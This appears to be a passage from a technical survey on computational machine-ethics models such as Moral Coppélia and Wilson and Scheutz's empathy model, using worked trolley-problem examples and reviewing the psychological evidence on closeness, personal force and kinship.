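With the bars in place, the agent's current mood can change what it does. Suppose it wants an excitement of 0.5 and has a persistence factor of 0.5. It believes that shoplifting brings an excitement of 0.6 and that leaving the shop brings 0.1. If the agent is bored, with a current excitement of 0, it expects 0.3 from shoplifting and 0.05 from leaving, so shoplifting is closer to what it wants. If its current excitement is 0.9, it expects 0.75 from shoplifting and 0.5 from leaving, so this term favours leaving.

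But when the agent wants none of an emotion, such as guilt, the amount carried over is the same for every action and cancels out when actions are compared. Persistence then only shrinks the differences between actions. A factor of 0.5 halves them.

The earlier rule used involvement, a feeling towards a particular person, so strong involvement with the patient would favour treating her warmly. The emotional-state term in the 2014 rule instead measures how the agent itself will feel. The patient affects this term only through the emotions the robot expects to have about her, which invites the objection that the agent is serving its own feelings. In the burning ward, the term would favour saving her only if the robot expected losing her to upset it more than losing the five strangers.

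### The trolley and footbridge simulation

Pontier and colleagues added affect partly to reproduce the fact that most people answer the trolley and footbridge cases differently. In a 2012 simulation, the duty score could not reproduce this difference alone, but it could when combined with the emotion model. The 2014 paper reports the result without the parameter values, but invented numbers can illustrate how such a system can produce it.

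In this example, the agent has no goals of its own in the matter, so only the duty score and the emotional-state term count, with weights that add up to 1. Hitting the switch and pushing the man have the same outcome, so both get a duty score of 0.8, while doing nothing gets 0.2.

For the feelings, suppose the only emotion is guilt, the agent wants none, and persistence is zero. It expects a guilt of 0.5 from hitting the switch, 0.9 from pushing and 0.4 from letting the five die. The emotional-state terms are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. If $w$ is the weight of the duty score, the totals are:

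$$\text{switch}=0.8w+0.5(1-w)=0.5+0.3w$$

$$\text{push}=0.8w+0.1(1-w)=0.1+0.7w$$

$$\text{nothing}=0.2w+0.6(1-w)=0.6-0.4w$$

Switching beats doing nothing when $0.7w>0.1$, that is, when $w$ is above about 0.14. Doing nothing beats pushing when $1.1w<0.5$, that is, when $w$ is below about 0.45. Between these two values, the agent gives the usual human answers, which are to switch but not to push.

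| Weight of duty score | Switch | Push | Do nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.56 | Nothing in either case |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.48 | Switches, but doesn't push |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 | Switches and pushes |

The range also depends on persistence. If half of the current emotion carries over and the agent starts with no guilt, the expected guilt is halved for all three actions. The human pattern then appears only when $w$ is between about 0.08 and 0.29. An agent with a weight of 0.3 would now push the man, although its duties and its beliefs about guilt have not changed.

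The duty score alone could not distinguish pushing from switching, because the program received the same moral numbers for both. Any additional term with different numbers for the two actions could separate them, whether or not it stood for an emotion.

The agent's own utility can do this too. Suppose the duty score and the agent's own utility each have a weight of 0.5, and feelings have a weight of 0. The agent has an ambition of 0.9 to stay out of prison. It believes that pushing the man hinders this goal to a degree of 0.9, hitting the switch to a degree of 0.3, and doing nothing not at all. The utilities are then −0.81, −0.27 and 0.

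$$\text{switch}=0.5(0.8)+0.5(-0.27)=0.265$$

$$\text{push}=0.5(0.8)+0.5(-0.81)=-0.005$$

$$\text{nothing}=0.5(0.2)=0.1$$

This agent also hits the switch and refuses to push, but only because it is worried about prison.

The 2012 simulation therefore shows that a sum of duties and feelings can reproduce the human answers. It doesn't show that feelings cause those answers in people, and it doesn't explain why pushing feels worse, since someone has to supply that belief to the program. Pontier and colleagues later compared versions of the model with people's answers about criminal choices, which is a more demanding test than two cases with one known answer each.

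### Does the victim's nearness explain the answer?

Pontier and colleagues argue that pushing feels worse because the man on the footbridge is close by, while the people on the tracks are far away. They cite the 2001 brain-scanning study in support, but it did not vary how far away the victim was.

They also give a nursing example that involves another kind of closeness. One patient needs help in the toilet and five others need to be fed. A nurse might attend to the five, but might choose differently if the one patient were the nurse's young daughter. She is close to the nurse because of their relationship, and still would be if she were in another building. The man on the footbridge is within arm's reach, but he is a stranger. If a designer used one variable for both kinds of closeness, the robot would favor whoever was standing next to it.

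Five years before the 2014 paper, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, had tested physical nearness separately. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, and each person judged one of four versions of the footbridge case. A man called Joe could stop the trolley by:

- pushing the victim with his hands
- pushing him with a pole
- opening a trapdoor under him with a switch beside him
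- opening the trapdoor with a switch some distance away

Moving the switch away from the victim made no significant difference to how acceptable people found the act (p = 0.74). Using a pole instead of hands made no significant difference either. But people found it less acceptable to push the victim with a pole than to use the switch beside him, even though Joe was close to the victim and didn't touch him in either version. Greene and colleagues attribute this to "personal force", meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim.

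In a second experiment's scenario, a speedboat had to lose a passenger to save five swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people rated pushing the passenger out by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off the back 3.3.

The effect of personal force also depended on intention. In another version of the trolley case, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in his way. People were more critical if Joe pushed the man off to get past than if he ran across and knocked him off as a side effect. When the harm was a side effect, personal force made no significant difference.

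Later studies support the role of personal force. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. They excluded about four-fifths of the participants from the main analysis, often because those people already knew such dilemmas. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries, and this result held when the researchers included people who knew the dilemmas. With all the exclusions, only the Western group gave strong evidence that the effect depends on intention. *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making*, a preprint with 268 participants, also found that personal force lowered acceptability. *To beckon or not to beckon* (2024) found effects of both personal force and harm used as a means.

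### New evidence for an effect of distance

A more recent study gives nearness a larger role. In *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) showed people interactive first-person videos of the footbridge case. In the first part, 261 participants could sacrifice the victim by pushing him, shooting him or pulling a lever that opened a trapdoor (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*). People were less willing to do it when the method required them to be closer. Since the method and the distance changed together, this result alone cannot separate the effect of nearness from that of personal force.

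The second part solves this problem, but it had only 46 participants. The action was always pulling a lever, and only the visible distance to the victim changed. People were again more willing to sacrifice him when he seemed farther away, but Alfeo and colleagues found that only large differences in perceived distance influenced choices.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 result, but the tasks were different. Greene and colleagues gave people a text and a diagram and asked whether Joe's act was acceptable, whereas Alfeo and colleagues put people in Joe's position and asked them to choose. Distance may matter more when people see the victim and have to act themselves. The effect also comes from a small sample and may not hold up in a larger one.

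Other experiments suggest that seeing the victim doesn't always make people less willing to harm him. In *Virtual Morality*, 10% of people who read the footbridge case said they would push the man, but 63.3% of those who experienced it in virtual reality pushed him. One explanation in the paper is that virtual reality also makes the deaths of the five more vivid. If so, a model that bases guilt only on how near the one victim is leaves out the emotional effect of the other five deaths.

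*Moral Judgment and empathic/Deontological Guilt* (Migliore, 2018) reports that people gave more utilitarian answers when they imagined being physically close to potential victims. But the main comparison was with dilemmas in which they imagined an authority beside them, so the authority may explain the difference.

The distance study offers some support for the emotional-state term. Participants rated their emotions about both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Their emotions about the rejected option were consistently stronger, and guilt, shame and regret were strongest when the victim was close. Kara-Yakoubian reports this as a sign that people anticipate how both options will feel and choose the less distressing one, which is close to what the 2014 rule computes. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, so those who refused to push may have described pushing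 as terrible to justify their answer.

Nearness may contribute to the footbridge answer, but there is only weak evidence that it is the main explanation. Personal force has much broader support, though it isn't the full explanation either. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, points out that personal force and the distinction between means and side effects cannot explain why people judge the looping track differently from the trapdoor. Both cases use the victim as a means, and neither involves personal force.

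The formula for expected satisfaction accepts any belief about guilt, so it works whether or not nearness is the right explanation. The explanation matters when a designer has to set that belief for a new case. If expected guilt depended only on distance, the agent would treat a trapdoor switch beside the victim much like a push, and a distant one much like the trolley switch. But the 2009 participants judged the two trapdoor cases about equally.

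Neither explanation applies to the care robot in the burning ward, because the robot pushes nobody and may be equally far from both rooms. For the robot to expect more distress from losing its own patient than from losing a stranger, the designer has to represent its bond with the patient in some other way.

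## Giving more weight to people the agent is close to

A closeness weight is one way to represent the robot's bond with the patient. It makes the patient's own loss count for more, regardless of how the robot expects to feel about that loss.

Wilson and Scheutz presented a model of this kind in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements* (2015). They wanted to explain why people answer the trolley case differently depending on who is on the side track. If a cousin is there instead of a stranger, the act, its causes and the number of deaths stay the same, so a rule about means and side effects can't explain the difference in answers.

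### Scoring an imagined course of events

The model represents each option, including doing nothing, as a series of states. Each state has a list of facts that hold in it, such as "the trolley is moving" or "one person is dead". Every fact has a fixed utility, whatever the context. For example, hitting someone always has a negative utility, even when the aim is to put a dislocated shoulder back into place. The benefit is a separate fact with a positive utility.

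If a fact is a means to the agent's goal, the model enlarges its utility. It then adds everything up into a score that Wilson and Scheutz call moral expectation:

$$ME(A)=\sum_{s}\sum_{p\in s} m(p)\,u(p)$$

Here $s$ runs over the states that follow from action $A$, $p$ runs over the facts in each state, and $u(p)$ is the utility of a fact. The means multiplier $m(p)$ is a number $\mu$ greater than 1 if the fact is a means to the goal, and 1 if it isn't. The higher-scoring of two options counts as more permissible. The multiplier is meant to capture the principle of double effect.

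The paper gives no value for $\mu$, but invented numbers can show how the multiplier works. Suppose pushing a man has a utility of −0.4, his fall −0.6, the trolley hitting him −0.8 and his death −1. The trolley hitting the five has a utility of −4, and their deaths −5. Throwing a switch has a slightly positive utility in the model, say 0.2. The example counts each fact once and leaves out facts about who stays alive. On the footbridge, the push, the fall and the collision are means of stopping the trolley, but the man's death is not, because his body would stop it even if he survived.

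| Option | Score with $\mu=1$ | Score with $\mu=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the switch | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Push the man | −2.8 | −10 |
| Do nothing | −9 | −9 |

Without the multiplier, both ways of saving the five rank above doing nothing. With a multiplier of 5, the agent hits the switch but does not push, which is the usual human pattern.

This heavily penalizes using someone as a means but, unlike HERA's double-effect check, doesn't rule it out. If there were six people on the track, doing nothing would score −10.8, so the agent would push.

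Wilson and Scheutz compared the model's scores with permissibility ratings that John Mikhail reported for six versions of the trolley problem. The correlation was 0.949. It was highest when the model had both the multiplier and different utilities for different facts. The versions that most people permitted scored above doing nothing, and one that 48% permitted scored close to doing nothing.

The fit is good, but it is based on only six ratings. The utilities come from an ordering of fourteen kinds of fact that Wilson and Scheutz chose by intuition, and they report that changing the order can greatly affect the results. They also wrote out the states by hand and marked which facts were means, because the simulation that was supposed to do this was still under development. The results could also depend on how a person divides the story into states. Taken literally, the formula counts a fact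 once for every state in which it holds, so adding another state after the crash would count the deaths again.

### The empathy weight

To bring in feelings, Wilson and Scheutz multiply the utility of each fact by an empathy weight for the person it concerns. Facts about things, such as the trolley, keep a weight of 1. For a person, the weight is a product of three numbers:

$$emp=\text{prosocial}\times\text{cognitive}\times\text{emotional}$$

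Cognitive empathy is the agent's estimate of what the other person feels. The model assumes that everyone on the tracks is afraid and sets this to −1. Emotional empathy is how far the agent shares the feeling, which the model bases on genetic relation:

$$\text{emotional}=c\times\text{genetic relation}+1$$

The relation is 0 for a stranger, 0.125 for a cousin and 0.5 for a child, parent or sibling, and $c$ sets how much the relation matters. Prosocial concern is the motivation to help, and its value is larger for a two-year-old ($\rho$) than for anyone older.

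The printed version has a sign error. According to the text, prosocial concern should be negative so that it cancels the negative value for fear, but the printed function gives $\rho$ for a two-year-old and 1 for everyone else, both positive. The empathy weight would then be negative, and killing someone would raise an action's score. Anyone rebuilding the model would need to use $-\rho$ and −1 instead, which makes the weight $c\times\text{relation}+1$ for most people and $\rho$ times that for a two-year-old.

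Since cognitive empathy never changes, the weight does not depend on how anyone feels. Despite its name, it is a closeness weight with an extra factor for small children. Using a real estimate of distress would cause a problem because the three parts are multiplied together. A patient who slept through the fire would have a fear of 0, so her weight would be 0 and her death would not count.

### When one person outweighs five

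Suppose only deaths count, each stranger's death costs 1, and the one person on the side track has a closeness weight of $w$. Hitting the switch costs $w$ and doing nothing costs 5, so the agent refuses to hit the switch once $w$ is above 5. For a sibling, this means:

$$0.5c+1>5,\quad\text{so}\quad c>8$$

If the sibling is two years old and $\rho$ is 2, the condition becomes $2(0.5c+1)>5$, and $c$ only has to exceed 3.

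Wilson and Scheutz used human answers from *Evolution and the Trolley Problem* by Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), who approached 652 people at a farmers' market in the United States. Each person read one of 32 versions of the trolley case and quickly answered whether they would flip the switch. The versions varied the age, sex and relation of the person on the side track. The table shows the answers, averaged over all ages, beside the value of $c$ at which the model would refuse.

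| Person on the side track | Relation | Would flip the switch | Model refuses if $c$ is above | Same, for a two-year-old with $\rho=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0 | 77.4% | never refuses | never refuses |
| Cousin, great-aunt or great-uncle | 0.125 | 51.8% | 32 | 12 |
| Half-sibling, grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew | 0.25 | 47.4% | 16 | 6 |
| Child, parent or sibling | 0.5 | 34.3% | 8 | 3 |

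The thresholds depend on five deaths being five times as bad as one. Wilson and Scheutz require this, but they also say that neighbouring facts in their ordering differ by equal steps. One death is six places below zero and five deaths are eight, so equal steps would make five deaths only a third worse than one. The agent would then refuse to sacrifice anyone with a weight above 1.33, and a $c$ of 0.67 would be enough to protect a sibling. The two conditions can't both hold, and the paper gives no value for $c$ or $\rho$ that would settle which matters more.

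### Kin and partners

With the empathy weight, the model's scores correlated with people's answers at 0.85, so they account for about 72% of the variation. In every condition where the model's scores favored doing nothing, fewer than half of the people said they would flip the switch.

The simple treatment of age fits the data quite well. Only 34.0% would flip the switch on a two-year-old, compared with 56.2% for a 20-year-old, 58.5% for a 45-year-old and 62.0% for a 70-year-old. But Wilson and Scheutz gave two-year-olds their own factor because they saw the largest difference there, so this part of the fit is not a prediction.

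The treatment of kinship looks less convincing. In the formula, a cousin gets a quarter of the extra weight that a sibling gets. But the share of people willing to flip the switch is 25.6 percentage points lower for a cousin than for a stranger, and 43.1 points lower for the closest relatives, so the drop for a cousin is about 60% as large. Being related at all seems to matter a great deal, and the degree of relation matters less. A fixed bonus for any relative, plus a smaller term for the degree of relation, would probably fit better.

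Genetic relation also can't explain why people favor a spouse or partner. In a second study, Bleske-Rechek and colleagues asked 956 students about versions of the dilemma in which the lone person was about their own age. Between 73% and 80% would sacrifice a person of the same sex, the opposite sex or unstated sex. When the person was their "current romantic partner", 50.0% of single students would do it, but only 24.8% of those in a relationship.

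Bleske-Rechek and colleagues interpret the results of both studies as an evolved tendency to protect people who share one's genes or might help to pass them on. The gap between single and attached students fits this theory, but it also suggests that the bond itself matters, since both groups read the same words and only the attached students had a partner to picture. Under the 2015 formula, a partner has a genetic relation of 0 and gets the same weight as a stranger.

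The same would be true of the care robot's patient. A designer could keep the formula but replace genetic relation with a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the robot's bond. With a bond of 1, any $c$ above about 1.8 would give the patient a weight greater than the 2.8 needed in the burning ward.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody knows how many of these people would really let five strangers die. There is some evidence that kinship also affects the sacrifices people actually make. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) cite an experiment in which people kept up an uncomfortable physical exercise for longer when the reward went to a close relative than to a distant one.

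### Members of one's own group

Wilson and Scheutz also tried the model on bonds with a group, using data from *Dying and killing* (Swann et al., 2010), which studied Spaniards' attachment to Spain. Participants picked the picture that best showed their relationship to their country. The pictures ranged from two separate circles, one for the self and one for the group, to the self circle entirely inside the group circle. Swann and his co-authors call people who chose the last picture "fused" with their country.

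In the experiment that the model was meant to match, 207 students imagined a trolley heading for five Europeans. They could let the five die, divert the trolley so that it killed one Spaniard, or jump in front of it themselves.

| Choice | Not fused with Spain | Fused with Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Let five Europeans die | 62.6% | 32.1% |
| Kill one Spaniard | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| Sacrifice oneself | 23.6% | 63.1% |

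Wilson and Scheutz represented group membership as emotional empathy and fusion as prosocial concern. The model correctly gave the lowest score to killing the Spaniard. They acknowledge that they had no other data to check how the model handles self-sacrifice.

We can learn little about the closeness weight from this result, because every participant had a Spaniard on the side track. Without a version with a foreigner there, we can't tell whether people spared the Spaniard because of his nationality. They may have thought it wrong to kill anybody when they could sacrifice themselves instead.

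The other experiments by Swann et al. offer better evidence that a bond with a group has limits. In one, 66 Spaniards chose between dying to save five Europeans, dying to save five Americans, and doing nothing, which would let all ten die. Fused participants mostly chose to die for the Europeans, while the others mostly chose to do nothing. The fused participants' attitude to Americans, measured separately, didn't explain their choice.

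In all four experiments, people's scores on a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with Spain did not predict their choices once the analysis included fusion. A designer who bases the weight on how warmly someone talks about a group could therefore miss the bond that affects their choices.

### When everyone at risk is a brother

In *Hamilton vs. Kant*, Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012) asked 1,290 participants about killing one person to save five. The people at risk could be strangers, friends or brothers, and in some cases all six had the same relationship to the participant. Participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers.

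The 2015 model favors doing nothing over pushing by a wider margin when all six people are brothers than when they are strangers, while people's answers move in the opposite direction. The margin widens because the empathy weight multiplies every fact about a person, including the fact that the agent pushes him. If each brother has a weight of 3, the footbridge scores from the earlier example change from −10 to −30 for pushing and from −9 to −27 for doing nothing, so the gap grows from 1 to 3.

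The direction comes out right if closeness multiplies what people stand to lose but does not multiply the wrongness of killing. Let $K$ be a fixed cost of killing someone, which is the same for everybody. The agent then kills one person to save five with the same weight $w$ when:

$$5w-w>K,\quad\text{or}\quad w>\frac{K}{4}$$

If $K$ is 6, the agent refuses when strangers are involved, because their weight of 1 is below 1.5, but goes ahead when brothers with a weight of 2 are involved. A designer who wants both a closeness weight and a means multiplier should therefore probably keep them separate by applying the closeness weight only to people's welfare.

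But a fixed penalty doesn't explain everything. Kurzban and colleagues also asked 94 people whether they would push one stranger off a footbridge to save five of their brothers, and 43.6% said no. *Refusal of Killing a Stranger to Save Five Brothers* (Oda, 2013) repeated the question with 115 Japanese students, and 43.5% said no.

In the earlier footbridge example, an agent following the 2015 model would push the stranger once each brother's weight exceeded about 1.1. With a fixed cost $K$ for pushing, someone who gives each brother a weight of 5 would refuse only if $K$ were above 24. For people who refuse even in this case, the ban on pushing may work more like a constraint than a cost.

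Oda also asked whether pushing would be wrong, and 74.8% said it would. Since 56.5% would push, at least 31% of the students must have said they would do something they considered wrong. This matters for the 2015 model because Wilson and Scheutz fitted the basic version to ratings of what is permissible and the version with empathy to answers about what people would do, but treated both as the same score. Having a brother on the tracks may change what someone would do without changing what they think is right. A robot that learned its weights from such answers would learn what people are tempted to do as well as what they consider moral.

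Another result suggests that closeness and the wrongness of causing harm are separate. If weight simply grew with closeness, people should care most about pain to themselves. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which people chose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of painful electric shocks. On some trials they would receive the shocks, and on others an anonymous stranger would. The model that best described their choices gives the more harmful option the value:

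$$V=(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m-\kappa\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is the person's aversion to harm. On average, $\kappa$ was higher when the stranger received the shocks, so people wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves.

In brain scans of people who showed this pattern more strongly, areas that track value responded less to money gained by shocking the stranger than to money gained by shocking themselves. Responses to the stranger's pain did not predict the pattern. This suggests that the pattern arose because people valued money less when it came from someone else's pain, not because they cared more about the stranger than about themselves. If so, $\kappa$ does not measure closeness, and it would be a mistake to use it as a closeness weight in a program.

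### Utilities that include other people's utilities

In the 2015 model, the weight comes from a formula that somebody has to fill in. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, set out to explain how a child could work out such weights by watching other people. In their model, other people's welfare is part of the agent's own utility:

$$U_i=(1-\gamma_i)R_i+\gamma_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}R_j$$

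$R_i$ is the agent's own welfare and $R_j$ is the welfare of person $j$. The number $\gamma_i$ runs from 0 for a completely selfish agent to 1 for one that ignores its own welfare. The closeness weight $\alpha_{ij}$ says how much agent $i$ cares about person $j$, and it has two sources:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\phi_{ij}+\sum_{p}w_i^{p}\,f^{p}(i,j)$$

The sum covers general principles about relationships: kinship, shared group, having helped each other, belonging to the same cooperative community, and simply being a person. For each principle $p$, the function $f^p$ is 1 if the relationship holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i^p$ is the weight the agent gives that principle. The extra term $\phi_{ij}$ represents the agent's feelings about a particular individual that no principle explains.

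This separates duty from attachment, which the 2015 model mixes together. A duty to look after one's family applies even to a cousin one has never met. The $\phi$ term represents attachment. If the care robot gives every person a weight of 0.1 and has no other relevant principle, it goes to its patient when $0.9(0.1+\phi)>2.5(0.1)$, or when $\phi$ is above about 0.18. A designer who disliked this could lower $\phi$ without changing the robot's general principles.

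The model doesn't always pick the option with the highest expected utility. It picks each option with a probability that grows with its expected utility:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,EU(a')}}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random, and the agent chooses the best option more reliably as $\beta$ increases. This randomness is sensible in a model of people, who are inconsistent, but it would be alarming in a rescue robot. For example, if $\phi$ is 0.2, the two rooms have expected utilities of 0.27 and 0.25 (leaving out $\gamma$), and with a $\beta$ of 10 the robot goes to its patient 55% of the time.

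The choice rule shifts the agent's choice in the right direction in the case with six brothers. Saving five and losing one is a larger gain when each brother has a larger weight, so the agent becomes more likely to do it. But the equations include only people's welfare, not the act itself. They treat pushing a man and hitting a switch the same if the same people die, and the agent never prefers to let five brothers die instead of one. It would need something like the fixed penalty $K$ to give the usual answer on the footbridge.

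### Working out the weights from choices

A learner can use the choice rule to infer a person's weights from their choices. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the observed choices is proportional to the probability of those choices given the weights, multiplied by the prior probability of the weights.

Suppose a learner sees a woman save one relative instead of five strangers, and she gives each stranger a weight of 0.1. The learner considers two possible weights for relatives, 0.2 and 0.8, and at first finds them equally likely. If we leave out $\gamma$, the five strangers are worth 0.5 in total. With a $\beta$ of 5, a woman who gives relatives 0.2 would make this choice 18% of the time, and one who gives them 0.8 would make it 82% of the time. The learner should now be 82% confident in the higher weight. If she makes the same choice again, its confidence rises to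 about 95%.

The learner works out a weight for kinship in general, so it can also predict how she would treat a relative it has never seen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a further layer, in which people in the same group tend to have similar weights, so after watching several members, the learner can make a reasonable guess about a new member's weights.

The test used a simulated society of 20 agents. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by its own relatives and group. It quickly worked out the weights of those agents but remained unsure about the other group. It was slow to learn which pairs of agents had a history of helping each other, because such pairs were rare.

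The simulated agents chose by the same equations that the learner assumed, so the test shows that the method can recover weights when its assumptions are true. Real choices may have other causes. The learner would infer that the 43.5% who would not push a stranger to save their brothers care unusually little about their brothers. It also infers weights for principles and hidden relationships, but it does not estimate $\phi$ from other people's choices. If it observed a nurse who always put one patient first, it might infer that she valued reciprocity.

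Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) built on this approach in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* to learn from human moral judgements, with self-driving vehicles in mind.

### How an attachment can change the rules

In the systems described so far, attachment competes with the agent's principles but doesn't change them. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, it can also change them. The learner compares how much it cares about each person, including any attachment, with how much it should care under its principles. It then adjusts the weights of the principles to minimize the sum of the squared differences.

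Suppose a learner gives a weight of 0.4 to members of its own group and 0.1 to all people. Its principles therefore give group members a total of 0.5 and outsiders 0.1. It knows ten outsiders and becomes attached to one of them, with a $\phi$ of 0.3. Its actual concern for her rises to 0.4, while its concern for the other nine stays at 0.1. The weight for all people that best fits the ten outsiders is their average, 0.13. The weight for the group falls to 0.37, which keeps the total for group members at 0.5. The learner's attachment to one outsider has therefore raised the weight its principles give the other nine from 0.1 to 0.13.

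Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to Huckleberry Finn, whose bond with Jim, a man escaping slavery, comes to conflict with the racial morality he grew up with. They point out that people can remove such a conflict in other ways. A father who rejects gay people and learns that his son is gay might change his principles, but he might also make an exception for his son or love him less.

These results also come from simulations, but there is some related evidence from people. *Moral alchemy* (2017) tested whether love can give moral importance to something that had none. Participants considered behaviours that a loved one cared about more than they did. They rated these behaviours as more morally important than when they considered them outside a caring relationship. This effect goes beyond the equation above, in which the agent counts a loved one's welfare but does not take on her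 concerns.

A care robot that adjusted its principles in this way might become kinder to every patient after three years with one of them. Hostility would spread in the same way. If the learner in the example came to dislike one outsider, with a $\phi$ of −0.3, its weight for all people would fall from 0.1 to 0.07, so it would also give less weight to the other nine outsiders.

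## How the weights are set and what they mean

Unlike the learner in the last example, Moral Coppélia cannot revise its own principles, so someone has to give it three weights: one for duties, one for the agent's own goals and one for its feelings. The weights can come from the designer's judgement, from fitting the model to people's choices, or from measuring somebody's personality.

### Weights chosen by a designer

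Pontier and Hoorn chose the weights in the duty score themselves. They relied on a consensus in medical ethics that only ranks the duties, and they did not explain the gaps between 1, 0.74 and 0.52. Weights of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, or of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, would match the same ranking, but neither set fits the six test cases.

The right ranking may also vary from place to place. Pontier and Hoorn cite work by the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, in which the ranking and meaning of values depended on the type of care, the task, the caregiver and the patient. They also describe a hospital robot called TUG, whose behaviour suited one ward but not another. Workers on a post-natal ward loved it, while workers on an oncology ward found it rude and annoying, and kicked it when they were frustrated enough.

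### Fitting the model to criminal choices

A designer can instead look for the weights that best predict what people do. Pontier did this in 2013 with the crime researcher Jean-Louis van Gelder and the psychologist Reinout de Vries. Pontier and colleagues summarised the study a year later.

Van Gelder had argued that people decide whether to commit a crime in two modes. In the "cool" mode, they consider the risk of being caught, the severity of the punishment and how the crime would harm them in the long run. In the "hot" mode, they respond to how they feel at that moment, and the risk of being caught makes little difference. These modes resemble two of the terms in Moral Coppélia, so crime was a natural test for the model.

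The researchers asked 153 participants to estimate how probable it was that they would make the criminal choice in four scenarios. Participants also rated the risk and their negative feelings about the decision. A questionnaire measured their Honesty-Humility, one of the six dimensions of a personality model called HEXACO. People who score high on it tend to be sincere and modest, dislike fraud, and care little about status or wealth. The researchers linked each measure to a part of the program:

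| Measure | Part of Moral Coppélia |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Expected utility for the agent's own goals |
| Negative feelings | Emotional-state term |
| Honesty-Humility | Weight of the duty score |

They gave each participant a matching artificial agent, tuned the model's parameters on the first half of the sample, and used the same parameters to predict the choices of the second half. This is a sensible precaution because a model with more parameters can always fit the data it was tuned on at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but parameter values that only fit chance patterns in the first half won't help predict the second.

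The full model predicted the second half better than versions that used only the moral, only the rational or only the affective part. Pontier and colleagues call the prediction error "relatively low", but they give no error figures for any version, so their summary doesn't show how much better the full model was. They also don't mention a version with two of the three parts. One that used risk and feelings without the duty score might have predicted just as well.

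The participants rated risk and feeling themselves, so the study tested whether a weighted combination of these ratings predicts choices, not whether the program can estimate how a crime would make someone feel.

Even a very good fit can leave the separate weights uncertain. People who expect to be caught are probably also more afraid. If risk and fear had the same effect on the score and always rose together, weights of 0.5 for risk and 0.3 for fear would give the same predictions as 0.2 and 0.6, because only the total of 0.8 would matter. The fit therefore couldn't show whether people mostly calculate, as the first pair would suggest, or are mostly frightened, as the second would.

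### Does honesty work as a weight?

Moral Coppélia gives an honest participant's agent a higher weight for duties and lower weights for risk and feelings. Honest people seem to take wrongdoing more seriously. In *The association between personality traits and third-party moral judgment*, 405 participants read short stories that varied whether a character intended harm and whether the victim was harmed. Those with higher Honesty-Humility judged the character more harshly overall.

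That is only loosely related to a weight on one's own duties, though. A weight multiplies the moral score, so a higher weight should widen the gap between verdicts on harmful and harmless acts. A person who is a little harsher about everything would also come out as harsher overall, but without a wider gap. People also do not always hold themselves to the standards they apply to others.

Van Gelder and de Vries's own research raises a more serious problem. In *Rational Misbehavior?* (van Gelder and de Vries, 2014), they gave undergraduates scenarios about illegal downloading and insurance fraud. Perceived risk and feelings of fear and worry about committing the crime mediated the relation between personality and criminal choice. Honest people seem to avoid crime partly because it looks riskier to them and frightens them more.

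If so, honesty changes what goes into the sum, and it isn't obvious that it should also change the weights. An honest participant has already rated the crime as risky and frightening. Moral Coppélia then lowers the weights on both ratings, so the same amount of fear deters an honest agent less than a dishonest one. That seems backwards if fear helps keep honest people from offending. However, a mediation analysis like this doesn't establish causation, and honesty could affect both the ratings and the weights.

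In a second experiment, van Gelder and de Vries had participants rely either on their thinking or on their feelings before they chose. Choices were more strongly related to perceived risk when participants had relied on thinking, and to negative feelings when they had relied on feelings. The weights therefore seem to depend on a person's state of mind as well as their character. Weights fitted to people calmly filling in a questionnaire may be wrong for the same people when they are angry.

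### A remainder that is not divided

Pontier and colleagues write that once Honesty-Humility has set the moral weight, they distribute the remaining weight over the rational and emotional parts. The formulas they print do something else:

$$w_{\text{eu}}=(1-w_{\text{mor}})+p_{\text{eu}}\,o_{\text{eu}}$$

$$w_{\text{emo}}=(1-w_{\text{mor}})+p_{\text{emo}}\,o_{\text{emo}}$$

Here $p_{\text{eu}}$ and $p_{\text{emo}}$ are the shares of the two parts, which sum to 1, and $o_{\text{eu}}$ and $o_{\text{emo}}$ are the optimal weights for the rational and affective factors. Suppose the moral weight is 0.4, the shares are equal, and the optimal weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Then $w_{\text{eu}}$ is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and $w_{\text{emo}}$ is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Adding the moral weight gives a total of 2.1, because each part gets the whole 0.6 left over from the moral weight, plus the extra 0.3 or 0.2.

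Changing the plus signs to multiplication signs doesn't repair this, because the two weights become 0.18 and 0.12 and the total is only 0.7. One version that does match the text is:

$$w_{\text{eu}}=(1-w_{\text{mor}})\,\frac{p_{\text{eu}}\,o_{\text{eu}}}{p_{\text{eu}}\,o_{\text{eu}}+p_{\text{emo}}\,o_{\text{emo}}}$$

with the same pattern for $w_{\text{emo}}$. The weights are then 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24.

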